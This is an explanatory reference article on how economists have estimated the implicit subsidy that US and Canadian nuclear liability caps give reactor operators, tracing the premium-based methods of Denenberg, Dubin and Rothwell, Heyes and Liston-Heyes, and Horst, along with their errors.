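# Estimates of the implicit subsidy created by nuclear accident liability caps

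## How a liability cap works and how its value is defined

A nuclear liability cap is a legal limit on what a reactor operator, or the reactor industry as a whole, must pay for the damage one accident does to other people. The best-known example is the Price-Anderson Act, which the US Congress passed in 1957 and which covers every commercial power reactor in the country. The operator owes nothing for damage above the cap. This protection has value to the operator every year the reactor runs, even though no US accident has come near the limit. Economists call that yearly value an implicit subsidy because no money changes hands unless an accident occurs, though some people deny that it is a subsidy. It is usually measured in dollars per reactor-year, meaning one reactor operating for one year, and published figures range from thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions.

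### Why Congress set a limit

Atomic energy in the United States was a government monopoly until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and run reactors under federal licence. The companies held back, in large part because private insurers could offer at most $60 million of liability cover, and a serious accident might cause many times that much damage. At hearings in 1956 and 1957, spokesmen for the utilities and equipment makers refused to take part without a limit on their liability, as Chief Justice Burger recounted in the 1978 Supreme Court opinion upholding the Price-Anderson Act.

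*The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report to Congress for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, describes two aims behind the law. Congress wanted enough money to be available to pay the victims of a catastrophic accident, and it wanted to remove the threat of enormous claims that was keeping private firms out of the industry. The original Act therefore required operators to buy the $60 million of private insurance, added a federal promise of $500 million, and capped liability at the total of $560 million (about $5 billion in 2019 dollars). Burger conceded in his opinion that any ceiling would be arbitrary in some sense, given how little anyone knew about the size of the risk.

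The economist Anthony Heyes, in the magazine Regulation (2002), says the cap was meant as short-term protection for an infant industry and was expected to last ten years. Congress has extended it repeatedly, most recently in 2024.

Over those decades, reactor operators and their insurers took over the federal government's share of the coverage. In 1975 Congress created the retrospective premium, a payment that the operator of every large reactor owes after an accident anywhere in the fleet, once the insurance at the damaged site runs out. The payment was at most $5 million per reactor, and each new reactor reduced the federal share. When the 80th large reactor received its licence in November 1982, these payments could total $400 million. Private insurance by then supplied another $160 million, so the two together covered the full $560 million cap, and the federal commitment to pay for accidents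 at large reactors ended. In 1988 Congress raised the payment to $63 million per reactor, which lifted the cap to more than $7 billion, and tied later increases to inflation.

### What claimants gain, and what they must still prove

A 1966 amendment to the Act also made it easier for victims to collect. It lets the NRC declare a serious release of radiation an "extraordinary nuclear occurrence". Defendants then give up most of their legal defences. Claimants don't have to prove fault, but they must show an injury or damaged property, the amount of the loss, and a causal link to the release. Arceneaux and colleagues note that almost all states have since adopted no-fault rules for such cases, so the waiver adds less than it did in 1966.

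Reitze and Rowe (1987), in the law-review article *The Price-Anderson Act*, describe the arrangement as a trade in which victims get fairly certain access to some compensation but give up a claim that might be larger, though a bankrupt utility might never pay it. They doubt that the trade is a good one because causation is hard to prove. Someone who develops cancer twenty years after a radiation release must still show that the reactor caused it. In the litigation over atmospheric bomb tests in Nevada, the court heard 24 representative cases and awarded damages in 10.

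A calculation that counts every dollar of off-site damage (harm to people and property outside the plant) will tend to overstate what the cap saves the operator, because even without a cap, the operator would not be liable for harm that nobody can prove in court.

The protection also covers anyone else who might be legally responsible, including reactor designers, parts suppliers and, in Reitze and Rowe's example, an airline whose aircraft hits the plant. Claimants can bring all their claims to the operator, who carries the obligation for all these parties. Some of the benefit that economists attribute to the operator therefore goes, at least at first, to its suppliers.

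### The layers today

The money now comes in two layers. The primary layer is ordinary liability insurance of $500 million for each site, the most that private insurers will sell. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*, dated July 2025, a single pool of companies, American Nuclear Insurers, provides all of this insurance, and a site with one reactor paid an average premium of about $1.1 million in 2025. The $500 million is a lifetime total for the site, according to American Nuclear Insurers' *Insurance* page, so earlier claims reduce the amount left for later ones.

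The next layer is the retrospective premium, now up to $158.026 million per reactor for each accident, with no more than $24.714 million payable in any one year. Both amounts were still in force in August 2026, according to the Electronic Code of Federal Regulations' *Provisions Applicable Only to Applicants and Licensees Other Than Federal Agencies*. The pool's 95 members are the 94 operating reactors and San Onofre 1, a closed unit in California. The Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Energy* (2026) also counts 94 licensed reactors, at 54 sites.

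In the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025), 95 payments of $158 million make $15.0 billion, and the primary layer brings the total to $15.5 billion. If claims exceed this, the NRC can add a 5% surcharge, which raises each payment to $165.9 million and the cap to about $16.3 billion. The cap rises or falls by about $166 million whenever a reactor joins or leaves the pool, and the NRC adjusts the premium for inflation every five years. Authority to cover new reactors lasts until December 31, 2065, but reactors already covered keep their protection for as long as they operate.

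The cap applies to each incident at each reactor, so the total limit is higher when an accident involves several reactors at one site. The Congressional Research Service calculates that an accident like the one at Fukushima in 2011, with releases from three reactors, would have a liability limit of $47.8 billion in the United States.

The $16.3 billion is also not cash in a fund, and an operator paying the yearly maximum would need more than six years to pay its share. At a discount rate of 5%, with payments at the end of each year and no surcharge, this reference calculates that an operator's $158 million share is worth about $132 million on the day of the accident, and the whole $15.5 billion about $13.1 billion. These are not published results. Earth Track's *Price-Anderson* (2019), a collection of posts by a group that studies energy subsidies, makes the same point about delayed payment.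 It also raises the risk of default, since one parent company may own many reactors and owe many premiums at once, just as regulators everywhere are demanding expensive safety work.

To guard against default, each operator must show every year that it could pay, through a bond, a letter of credit or sufficient cash flow. If an operator fails to pay, the NRC can pay for it and then take a lien on its property. Arceneaux and colleagues tested the finances of a sample of owners and concluded that the most they could afford was between $20 million and $50 million per reactor a year. The present limit of $24.7 million is near the low end of that range. No accident has yet strained the system. The largest payout so far, after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, came to about $71 million including legal costs, and the primary layer covered all of it.

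None of this money covers the operator's own losses, including repairs to the plant. The NRC separately requires at least $1.06 billion of insurance at each site for stabilising and cleaning up the reactor.

### Damage above the cap

It is easy to assume that the government pays for whatever lies above the cap. The Congressional Research Service's 2025 summary even describes the NRC as indemnifying operators against awards beyond the limit. Arceneaux and colleagues give a more precise account: for large reactors the federal indemnity effectively ended in 1982, and what remains is a procedure. The President sends Congress an estimate of the damage, a compensation plan and suggestions for where to find the money. Meanwhile a federal court controls the existing funds and must approve any payments beyond 15% of the limit. The stated goal is "full and prompt compensation", but the Act names no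 source of funds, and Congress would have to vote for them after the event. (Reactors under 100 megawatts are an exception. Their limit is still $560 million, and the federal government still covers the part above their required insurance.)

Taxpayers or victims bear the damages above the cap, and nobody can know in advance how much each will bear. Reitze and Rowe place the cost on the victims, arguing that people who live near a plant subsidise electricity users who may live far away.

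Arceneaux and colleagues collected the worst cases from risk studies that operators had filed when renewing their licences. Off-site economic costs in these cases ranged from $6.05 billion, well under the cap, to $56.8 billion, more than three times the cap.

Canada gave its operators a similar cap in 1970, while Japan and Germany set no limit on the operator's liability. Even when liability is unlimited, a company can pay only what it has. By 2016 the Japanese government had lent the owner of the Fukushima plant more than $120 billion, interest-free, according to Earth Track.

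### The implicit subsidy as a formula

Heyes argues in *Regulation* that a cap benefits the operator financially if there is any possible accident in which liability would exceed the cap. He compares this to the government offering to pay his car insurance premium, which would make him better off whether or not he ever crashed. Putting a value on the benefit requires knowing how likely accidents of each size are.

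Write S(x) for the exceedance probability, the chance that in a given year an accident at the reactor causes off-site damage greater than x. Let L be the cap and M the damage in the worst possible accident. Then:

Implicit subsidy = ∫ S(x) dx, from x = L to x = M, plus loading

The integral is the average damage above the cap per year. The 20-billionth dollar of damage occurs only in an accident that does at least $20 billion of damage, so the average yearly loss of that dollar is the probability of an accident that large in a given year. Adding up those probabilities for every dollar between the cap and the worst case gives the average yearly loss in that range. This assumes that two serious accidents at one reactor in the same year are too unlikely to matter. Loading is the part of an insurance premium that covers the insurer's costs, profit and risk-bearing rather than expected claims.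 The formula includes it because an operator that had to insure the excess would pay the full premium. The formula also assumes that, without the cap, the operator would pay or insure everything up to M, which a company with limited assets might not.

There is a complication about which L to use. An operator whose reactor melts down does not pay $16.3 billion. Its insurer pays the first $500 million, it owes $166 million for its own reactor, and the owners of the other 94 reactors pay the rest. It might seem, then, that the cap for a single operator is far lower than the cap for the industry. But each operator also owes money for accidents at everyone else's reactors. If all 95 are equally risky, each pays one ninety-fifth of the bill for accidents at 95 reactors, and on average that costs exactly as much as covering the same layer of damage at its own reactor alone. For valuing a typical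 reactor-year, the industry-wide limit is the right L. (For an operator deciding how much to spend on safety, the smaller sum that its own accident would cost it is what counts.)

### A worked example

Suppose a reactor can have accidents of only three sizes. The probabilities below are invented, the calculations are this report's own, and the cap is rounded to $16 billion.

| Off-site damage | Yearly probability | Expected damage per year | Damage above the cap | Expected damage above the cap per year |
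|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 1 in 10,000 | $100,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $20 billion | 1 in 100,000 | $200,000 | $4 billion | $40,000 |
| $200 billion | 1 in 1,000,000 | $200,000 | $184 billion | $184,000 |
| All accidents | | $500,000 | | $224,000 |

The integral gives the same answer. For x between $16 billion and $20 billion, either of the two larger accidents would exceed x, so S(x) is 11 in a million, and $4 billion times that is $44,000. For x between $20 billion and $200 billion, only the largest accident would exceed x, so S(x) is 1 in a million, and $180 billion times that is $180,000. The sum is $224,000.

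Expected total damage, here $500,000 a year, is the average harm to others from accidents at the reactor, regardless of who pays for it. It exceeds the value of the cap because $276,000 of it falls below the cap, and the industry pays that part through its insurance and retrospective premiums.

The operator avoids an average of $224,000 in damages, which is the expected damage above the cap. This figure depends heavily on the tail, the part of the distribution that covers rare and very costly accidents. If the $200 billion accident were ten times as likely, at 1 in 100,000, the figure would rise more than eightfold, to $1.88 million, and nobody can measure that probability directly. Doubling the cap to $32 billion would lower the original figure only to $168,000, because most of the excess comes from the $200 billion accident, which would also exceed the higher cap.

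The premium an insurer would charge for the excess is different again and can be much larger. An insurer that can spread this risk among many unrelated ones might charge twice the expected claims, or $448,000 per reactor-year. Investors might instead have to set aside $184 billion, enough for one worst-case accident somewhere in the fleet, and want an extra return of 1% a year for putting it at risk. That return would cost $1.84 billion a year, or $19.4 million for each of 95 reactors. Adding the expected claims brings the premium to about $19.6 million, more than forty times the first premium, even though the accidents and their probabilities are the same.

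Private insurers now offer $500 million of cover per site, and there is no market price for another $184 billion. An estimate that includes loading therefore depends on a guess about how insurers would behave, as well as a guess about accidents. An estimate without loading gives the average cost to taxpayers and victims, which is useful to know but may be well below what the operator would have to pay for cover.

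### Converting to cents per kilowatt-hour

Some authors state the subsidy per unit of electricity. A 1,000-megawatt reactor running 90% of the time produces about 7.9 billion kilowatt-hours a year (1,000,000 kilowatts × 8,760 hours × 0.9), so $1 million per reactor-year is about 0.013 cents per kilowatt-hour, and $100 million is about 1.3 cents. In the example, the $224,000 of expected damage above the cap is less than 0.003 cents per kilowatt-hour, and the $19.6 million premium is about 0.25 cents. Across the 94 operating US reactors, $1 million per reactor-year is $94 million a year.

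## Estimates inferred from insurance premiums

Cover for damage above the cap has no market price, but insurers sell cover for smaller accidents, and their premiums give some indication of how often they expect to pay claims. Wood, in *Nuclear Liability After Three Mile Island* (1981), compares this with drivers' use of seat belts, which is evidence of how safe they think driving is even if they have never calculated the odds. Insurers also lose money when they misjudge the risk, which is a reason to take their estimates seriously.

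Suppose an insurer pays all damage up to an amount K. Its average claims per year are then

Premium − loading = ∫ S(x) dx, from x = 0 to x = K

where S(x) is, as before, the yearly probability of an accident that does more than x of damage. The value of the cap, before loading, is the area under the same curve from L to M. So the premium fixes an area on the left of the curve, where accidents are small, and the estimate needs an area on the right. To get from one to the other, an economist has to assume how quickly S(x) falls as accidents get larger, usually with the help of an expert opinion about the worst case.

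### Denenberg's calculation

In November 1973 Herbert Denenberg, the Pennsylvania insurance commissioner, testified at a licensing hearing for the Three Mile Island plant. He started from insurers' prices for covering a typical reactor, which fell as the amount of cover rose. He assumed that 42% of each premium went to expenses and 58% to claims. Wood applied the same method to every layer of cover then on sale.

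| Layer of damage | Yearly premium per $1 million of cover | Implied yearly probability of an accident that large |
|---|---|---|
| First $1 million | $32,500 | 1 in 53 |
| 2nd to 5th million | $16,250 | 1 in 106 |
| 6th to 10th million | $6,500 | 1 in 265 |
| 11th to 20th million | $3,250 | 1 in 531 |
| 21st to 40th million | $1,625 | 1 in 1,061 |
| 41st to 95th million | $1,000 | 1 in 1,724 |

For example, the insurer of the 50th million dollars of damage pays out $1 million in any accident that causes at least $50 million of damage. It collects $1,000 a year for this coverage and spends $420 on expenses. With the remaining $580, it breaks even if such accidents happen about once in 1,700 years.

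Denenberg put the damage from a serious accident at about $40 billion. That is close to the total in an Atomic Energy Commission study from the early 1960s, which counted $17 billion of property damage, $13.5 billion for 45,000 deaths and $10 billion for 100,000 severe injuries. With a 1 in 1,700 chance of such an accident, the expected damage is about $23.5 million per reactor-year. This figure includes damage below the liability cap, but the cap at the time was only $560 million, so nearly all of the expected damage lay above it.

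The trouble is that the probability and the damage belong to different accidents. The 1 in 1,700 applies to accidents that do somewhere between $40 million and $95 million of damage or more, and the multiplication treats every one of them as a $40 billion catastrophe. Denenberg's own price list suggests otherwise. From the 6th million to the 40th, each doubling of the damage halves the implied probability. If that pattern continued beyond $95 million, an accident costing $40 billion would have a yearly probability of about 1 in 726,000. The expected damage between the $560 million cap and $40 billion would then be about $235,000 a year, a hundredth of Denenberg's figure. (This is the report's own arithmetic. The pattern might not continue, of course.)

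The 1 in 1,700 figure also seems odd given how the American insurance pools set their prices when commercial reactors were new, which Butler describes in *Liability Insurance for the Nuclear Energy Hazard* (1959). Underwriters used their judgment to price the first million dollars of cover, then a fixed rule to price the rest. Each of the next four millions cost half as much as the first, each of the next five a fifth, each of the next ten a tenth, each of the next twenty a twentieth, and each of the twenty after that a fortieth. The pools also charged at least $1,000 per million for power reactors.

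The 1973 prices follow this rule exactly. Above $40 million, the rule would have given $812.50 per million, so the insurers charged the $1,000 minimum instead. By this reading, Denenberg's probability comes only from the minimum price, less expenses. He would have found the same 1 in 1,700 for any power reactor whose first million of cover cost less than $40,000, regardless of how safe it was.

Wood noticed part of this problem. Insurers presumably thought a $90 million accident was less likely than a $50 million one, yet they charged the same for both layers of cover, so part of the price of the higher layer was probably payment for bearing risk. Denenberg's method assumes that insurers want no such payment and earn no unusual profit, but they sold all this cover through pools that might have been able to keep prices up. They also refused to sell more than $95 million of cover. That could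 mean they thought larger accidents were likely, or only that they had no way to spread such a large and unusual risk.

### Dubin and Rothwell's curve

In *Subsidy to Nuclear Power Through Price-Anderson Liability Limit*, Dubin and Rothwell (1990) replaced Denenberg's single accident with a curve covering accidents of every size. They needed two facts to fix the curve's position.

The insurance premium supplied one of them. In 1984 operators paid an average of $0.4 million a year for the first $160 million of cover. Dubin and Rothwell deducted 30% for loading, which left $0.28 million a year as the insurers' expected claims. The other fact came from the NRC, which had estimated in 1985 that a worst-case accident would do $10 billion of off-site damage and had a probability of 8 in 10 million per reactor-year. (The $10 billion covered only property, so it left out deaths and illness.)

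For the shape they used a log-logistic curve, which can be written as

S(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(a + b ln x))

Here a sets the height of the curve, and b sets how quickly it falls. Among large accidents, doubling the damage divides the probability by about 2^b, so an accident twice as large is half as likely if b = 1 and a quarter as likely if b = 2. Operations researchers had modelled a serious accident as a sequence of independent failures, each letting the accident escalate, and their models suggested a curve of this shape.

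A computer can search for the values of the two unknowns, a and b, that best fit the two facts. The last step is to add up the expected damage between the cap and the $10 billion worst case. Dubin and Rothwell found that the cap was worth $60 million per reactor-year when it was $560 million. After the 1988 amendments raised the cap to about $7 billion, its value fell to $22 million, which later papers cite as $21 million.

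The worst case by itself contributes almost nothing to these figures, since 8 in 10 million times $10 billion is $8,000 a year. Nearly all of the $60 million must come from accidents that do between $560 million and $10 billion of damage. Dubin and Rothwell had no premium for accidents in that range and no official estimate of them, so the height of the curve there depends on the shape they assumed.

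Their two facts also came from people who seem to have disagreed about the risk. In an earlier working paper, *Preparing for the Improbable*, Dubin and Rothwell (1987) compared the probability of a serious accident implied by the premiums with the NRC's estimate. They assumed an average premium of about $800,000, of which as much as 60% went to administration, and an average insurer loss of $35 million in a serious accident. This implies an annual probability of 0.4 × $800,000 / $35 million, or about 0.9%, at least thirty times the NRC's estimate for an average plant. They concluded that nuclear insurance was extremely expensive to run, that insurers saw far more risk than the regulator did, or both.

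The 1990 curve therefore runs from the insurers' prices to the regulator's estimate. If the insurers and the regulator assessed the same reactors differently, the curve may not describe any single set of beliefs. The premium is also uncertain, because the 1987 figure is twice the one in the 1990 paper, although both are for $160 million of cover and the dates are only a few years apart.

### What the insurer pays in a large accident

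Heyes and Liston-Heyes (1998), in *The Price-Anderson Subsidy Reconsidered*, found that Dubin and Rothwell (1990) had misread the insurance contract. The contract covered losses from $1 million to $160 million, which meant that the insurers owed the first $160 million of every accident, however large it was. Dubin and Rothwell assumed that the insurers paid only for accidents whose total damage fell within that range. After a $1 billion accident the insurers would pay $160 million, but Dubin and Rothwell's equation puts their payment at zero.

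In symbols, with f(x) for the probability density of an accident doing x million dollars of damage, Dubin and Rothwell had used

∫ x f(x) dx, from x = 1 to x = 160, = 0.28

and the correct condition is

∫ x f(x) dx, from x = 1 to x = 160, + 160 × S(160) = 0.28

The added term is the $160 million that the insurers pay in each accident that goes beyond their limit.

For example, suppose a hypothetical reactor can have only two kinds of accident, one doing $100 million of damage and the other, half as likely, doing $1 billion. If insurers pay only for the smaller kind, expected claims of $280,000 a year imply that it happens about once every 357 years and the larger about once every 714 years. The $1 billion accident exceeds the old $560 million cap by $440 million, so the expected damage above the cap is about $616,000 a year.

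If the insurers also pay $160 million towards the larger accident, the same $280,000 has to cover both accidents, so both must be rarer. The smaller accident now happens once in 643 years and the larger once in 1,286, and the expected damage above the cap drops to about $342,000. In this example, the misreading overstates the value of the cap by 80%.

The effect was much larger with the real data. Heyes and Liston-Heyes kept the rest of the method and got $13.3 million per reactor-year before the 1988 amendments and $2.3 million after. They concluded that Dubin and Rothwell had overstated the subsidy by a factor of four to ten. The corrected figures are still too high, because both papers also left a factor out of the formula for the density of the curve.

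### Ten scenarios for a Canadian reactor

The same method gives a far wider range of estimates when the assumed worst case varies. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, in *Capping Environmental Liability* (2000), applied it to a reactor at Darlington in Ontario. Canadian law limited the operator's liability to C$75 million per accident, a tiny amount by American standards. Ontario-Hydro, which owned the plant, paid C$125,000 per reactor in 1995 for insurance up to that limit. Deducting 30% for loading leaves C$87,500 a year in expected claims.

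Ontario-Hydro put the yearly probability of the most severe type of accident, an uncontrolled release of material from the core, at 3.8 in a million. Other estimates ran from less than 1 in a million to 11 in a million, and the analyst who gave the highest figure regarded it as a lower bound. Expert estimates of the off-site damage ranged from C$1 billion to C$100 billion, with most in the lower half of that range. Heyes and Liston-Heyes combined two probabilities with five levels of damage and fitted a separate curve to each of the ten pairs.

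Their results for the implicit subsidy are below, in millions of 1995 Canadian dollars per reactor-year.

| Worst-case damage | Worst-case probability 1 in 1,000,000 | Worst-case probability 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| C$1 billion | 0.67 | 1.37 |
| C$10 billion | 14.74 | 16.33 |
| C$20 billion | 31.44 | 33.36 |
| C$40 billion | 64.91 | 69.58 |
| C$100 billion | 164.20 | 208.35 |

The highest figure is about 310 times the lowest, although both are for the same reactor, premium and cap. Even in the mildest scenario, Ontario-Hydro would bear less than a fifth of the expected off-site damage.

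These figures include loading, the share of the premium that covers the insurer's costs and profit. Heyes and Liston-Heyes assumed that an insurer would cover damage above the cap on the same terms as damage below it, with loading at 30% of the premium. They acknowledge that they ignore whether anyone would sell such a policy. An insurer that had to set aside tens of billions of dollars for one reactor would probably want much more than 30%, so their estimates may be too low in this respect.

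In another respect, the estimates look too high. Making the worst case ten times as likely raises the subsidy by only 11% in the C$10 billion row, although it should have a large effect. Making the worst case larger raises the subsidy roughly in proportion.

This report's own rough arithmetic suggests what has gone wrong. Expected claims of C$87,500 a year allow for a C$75 million accident at most once in 857 years, so accidents that pass the cap can't be more frequent than that. In the scenario with a C$10 billion worst case and a probability of 1 in a million, Heyes and Liston-Heyes report expected damage above the cap of C$10.31 million a year. To produce that much, the accidents that pass the cap would have to exceed it by at least C$8.8 billion on average. Nearly all of them would have to be almost as bad as the worst case, which is much the same assumption that made Denenberg's figure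 misleading.

Two of the other scenarios fail the check outright. With a probability of 1 in 100,000, accidents that exceed the cap would have to exceed it by an average of C$41.7 billion if the worst case is C$40 billion, and by C$125 billion if it is C$100 billion. These averages are possible only if some accidents go far beyond the supposed worst case. The missing factor in the density formula may explain this, since the Canadian paper prints the same incomplete formula. The Canadian results seem safer to use as evidence of how sensitive the method is than as estimates for Darlington.

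### Whether insurers know the risk

Heyes later turned against the method. Writing in Regulation in 2002, he pointed out that economists use behaviour to infer what other people know and they don't. For example, an economist can learn whether a shopper prefers apples or oranges by watching what she buys. Applying this to nuclear insurance assumes that somebody inside the insurance company knows the true probabilities and has set the premium accordingly. Heyes says that no such person exists, that insurers and economists share a "symmetric ignorance", and that policymakers should treat the results as "heavily salted".

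This applies to his own correction as much as to the original. Heyes does not think his and Liston-Heyes's figure is closer to the truth than Dubin and Rothwell's, and says the true value might well be ten times higher than his own. His correction applied Dubin and Rothwell's method with a proper reading of the insurance contract, but did not show that the method works. He also quotes Rothwell as saying that it was time to re-examine the approach and that its results depended crucially on assumptions.

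Butler's account of the early insurance market supports Heyes. Butler wrote that setting the rates was largely a matter of "flying by the seat of your pants". The only loss experience came from government installations, and it was very good. The pools' committees compared reactors with other valuable things that rarely suffer a loss, such as the suspension bridges around New York and large ocean liners, but the comparisons were inconclusive. They also scored each reactor on its type, use, power, location and containment. This let them rank reactors, but not set the general level of prices.

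The pools looked at banking, among other fields, and learned that banks charged a quarter to a half of one percent a year for a stand-by loan, which is a promise to lend money later if the customer needs it. The underwriters reasoned that they too should earn something for putting large sums at risk, however remote the danger. At those rates, the fee on $1 million of cover would be $2,500 to $5,000 a year.

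Premiums since then have mostly stayed near that range. The table shows each premium divided by the amount of cover. These ratios were calculated for this report, as was the 1973 total, which adds up the layers in Denenberg's price list.

| Premium | Cover | Yearly cost | Cost per million of cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest US quotation by 1959 | $60 million | $364,000 | $6,100 |
| Typical US reactor, 1973 | $95 million | $250,000 | $2,600 |
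| US average, 1984 | $160 million | $400,000 | $2,500 |
| US average, 1987 | $160 million | $800,000 | $5,000 |
| Darlington reactor, 1995 | C$75 million | C$125,000 | C$1,700 |
| US site with one reactor, 2024 | $500 million | $1.1 million | $2,200 |

The last row uses the average premium published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Per million dollars of coverage, this premium is only slightly lower than in 1973, despite Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Fukushima and half a century of work on reactor safety. Insurers' view of the risk may have stayed steady. But an insurer that thought a serious accident practically impossible might have charged about the same amount just for committing its capital. In that case, expected claims are far below 70% of the premium, and a curve fitted to the 70% estimate starts too high.

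The 70% is also doubtful because it was an amount set aside for claims, which could be much larger than the claims the pools expected. Butler explains that the pools put roughly that share of each premium into a special fund and, after ten years, returned whatever they had not spent on claims to the policyholders. They designed the arrangement to avoid tax on money held against a catastrophe, but it also gave them less reason to get the price right at the start, since customers would eventually get much of an excessive premium back. Dubin and Rothwell mention in their 1987 paper that the insurers had paid refunds every year since 1967. In 1983 the insurers returned 37% of the premiums that operators had paid in 1973, even though the Three Mile Island accident had happened in between.

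By the 1980s the insurers were using more information than Butler's committees had used. They adjusted each premium for the reactor's size, the population and property nearby and, once the plant had run for two years, an engineering score based on factors such as radiation exposure and its record with regulators. This score could lower a premium by up to 20% or raise it by up to 30%. These adjustments are a sensible way to tell better plants from worse ones, but they provide little evidence of whether the average plant will have a catastrophe once in ten thousand years or once in a million.

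The best evidence on the other side comes from the Three Mile Island accident, for which Wood counted $25 million in settled damage claims. It happened after about 500 reactor-years of commercial operation in the United States. The 1973 prices imply that an accident of that size should happen about once in 1,060 reactor-years, so the insurers were off by a factor of about two. The government's *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975 had implied a rate of once in 33,000 reactor-years, which was off by a factor of 66. Wood concluded that private insurers had judged the risk better than the government had, and that it would be rash to continue overriding their judgment.

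A single accident is weak evidence for that, as Wood partly concedes, and insurers priced the 25th million by the fixed rule rather than by studying such accidents. Still, the comparison suggests that in the 1970s premiums were a reasonable guide to accidents costing tens of millions of dollars. But the value of the cap depended then on accidents costing more than $560 million, and now depends on those costing more than $16 billion. Insurers have never sold cover for either amount on a single US reactor, and the liability claims from Three Mile Island were far below both.

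## A formula error and what the premium data can show

Ronald Horst reused the premium method in a 2006 doctoral dissertation at the University of Maryland. He used the same premium, worst case and family of curves as the earlier American papers, and found that the cap was worth about $33,000 per reactor-year before 1988 and $3,000 after. Dubin and Rothwell had estimated $60 million and $22 million, and Heyes and Liston-Heyes $13.3 million and $2.3 million.

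### The missing factor

S(x) gives the yearly chance that an accident does more than x of damage. To work out average claims, the earlier papers used the density f(x), which measures how fast S(x) falls as x rises. It is roughly the chance of an accident that costs between x and x + 1 million dollars. If Q stands for a + b ln x, the log-logistic density is

f(x) = e^(−Q) / (1 + e^(−Q))² × b/x

Horst noticed that both papers had left out the last factor, b/x. Without it, the formula gives the density of Q rather than the density of damage. One unit of Q covers a narrow range of damage for small accidents but a range billions of dollars wide for large ones, and b/x converts the density of Q into the density of damage.

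The omission greatly changes the result if a and b stay the same. With the values Horst eventually found, the full formula gives a yearly probability of 8 in 10 million for an accident costing at least $10 billion, which matches the NRC's estimate. The shortened formula gives 3.3%, by this reference's calculation.

Horst solved the two equations with the full formula and got a = 2.612 and b = 1.241. For large accidents, with x in millions of 1985 dollars, his curve is very close to

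S(x) = 0.0734 × x^(−1.241)

This makes an accident costing more than $560 million a once-in-35,000-reactor-years event. The value of the old cap is the area under the curve from there to the worst case:

∫ S(x) dx, from x = 560 to x = 10,000
= (0.0734 / 0.241) × (560^(−0.241) − 10,000^(−0.241))
= 0.305 × (0.218 − 0.109)
= 0.033

That is $33,000 a year, before any loading. Starting the area at $7.15 billion, Horst's figure for the cap after 1988, gives about $3,000.

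Horst also restored a term for the worst case, a $10 billion accident. The earlier papers counted only the excess damage from accidents costing less than that. A $10 billion accident exceeds the old cap by $9.44 billion. Multiplying that excess by the accident's probability, 8 in 10 million, gives about $7,600, nearly a quarter of the $33,000. After 1988, the same term makes up about four-fifths of the total.

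### Why the estimate fell so far

The missing factor, which Horst blames for the inflated estimates, can't fully explain them. Suppose someone keeps the shortened formula and chooses a and b so that it matches both the premium and the NRC's estimate exactly. By this reference's arithmetic, b is then about 2.24 instead of 1.24. The larger b almost exactly makes up for the missing factor, so the cap is again worth about $33,000.

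The more likely cause is the way the earlier papers fitted the curve. Heyes and Liston-Heyes describe the procedure in their Canadian study and credit it to Dubin and Rothwell. For each of the two equations, they divided the left side by the right, which gives 1 when the fit is perfect. They then chose a and b to bring the product of the two ratios close to 1. They say this ensures that both ratios are close to 1, but the product is also 1 when one ratio is 1,000 and the other is one thousandth.

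The $13.3 million estimate does seem to require a bad fit. For a log-logistic curve to match the premium and still make the cap worth that much, it has to be almost flat. A $10 billion accident would then happen about once in a thousand reactor-years, which is more than a thousand times the probability that the curve was supposed to match. (This is again the reference's own calculation.)

The Canadian results have the same problem, and they barely change when the worst case becomes ten times as likely. The table below compares the published figures for a C$10 billion worst case with values calculated for this reference by satisfying both equations. All values are expected damage above the cap per reactor-year, before loading.

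| Probability of the worst case | Published | Both equations satisfied |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | C$10.31 million | C$58,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | C$11.42 million | C$282,000 |

With a proper fit, the value rises almost fivefold.

The published Canadian figures are close to the highest that would be consistent with the premium alone, without the expert probability. The premium is consistent with accidents above the C$75 million cap happening at most once in 857 years. If they happened that often and every one were a worst case, expected damage above the cap would be C$11.6 million a year for a C$10 billion worst case, C$23.2 million for C$20 billion and C$46.6 million for C$40 billion. Heyes and Liston-Heyes, using a lower probability, report C$10.3 million, C$22.0 million and C$45.4 million. The estimates are therefore little more than the premium scaled up by the size of the worst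 case.

### Too many small accidents, or almost none

Horst's corrected curve fits better but is hard to believe. It gives each reactor a 6.8% chance every year of an accident that does more than $1 million of off-site damage. At that rate, a fleet of 100 reactors would have about seven such accidents a year, and the industry would have had about 34 in the 500 or so reactor-years before Three Mile Island. Half of these accidents would do less than $1.8 million of damage. The curve includes so many small accidents because it has to match both the NRC's very low probability at $10 billion and insurance claims of $280,000 a year.

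McClure's *A Review of Nuclear Energy Insurance* reported in 1968 that the American insurance pools had incurred only $112,378 in losses and claims expenses since they opened in 1957. That total covered fuel plants, shipments and research reactors as well as power stations. Few power reactors were running then, so the record provides little evidence about catastrophes, but it is evidence against a steady stream of million-dollar accidents.

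A different curve can't remove the problem entirely. Insurers pay at most $160 million for any one accident, so their expected payout can reach $280,000 a year per reactor only if each reactor has at least a 0.175% chance of an accident each year, or one accident in 571 reactor-years. Horst thought even this minimum implausible. The NRC's 1985 estimate for a core melt was 0.03% a year.

He therefore questioned the $280,000 figure, which treats the refundable 70% of each premium as expected claims. A customer who expects a refund effectively pays less than the full premium for insurance. According to McClure, the pools' customers paid $357,000 in premiums for 1958 and got $241,000 back in 1968.

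Horst's first alternative model divides the premium into expected claims, expenses and profit, and the present value of the refund. He took Denenberg's 42% for expenses and profit, and discounted a 70% refund at 7% a year for ten years. The 42% and 70% can add up to more than 100% only because insurers earn interest on the money before they return it. This leaves about $120,000 a year for claims instead of $280,000. The chance of an accident costing over $1 million falls to 2.5% a year, still far above other estimates, and the value of the old cap falls to $28,000.

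Horst's model incorrectly makes a plant's refund depend on its own ten years without an accident. Butler and McClure both explain that the refund depended on the whole pool's losses, so a plant could get money back after its own accident or lose some of its refund because of an accident elsewhere. Treating the refund as nearly certain would change Horst's estimate by only a few thousand dollars.

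His second alternative sets the frequency of accidents directly, at 0.057% a year, and uses a log-logistic curve only for how much damage they do. That frequency is close to Denenberg's 1 in 1,700 and just above the lowest value consistent with the premium under Horst's accounting. Under this alternative, the value of the old cap rises to $239,000.

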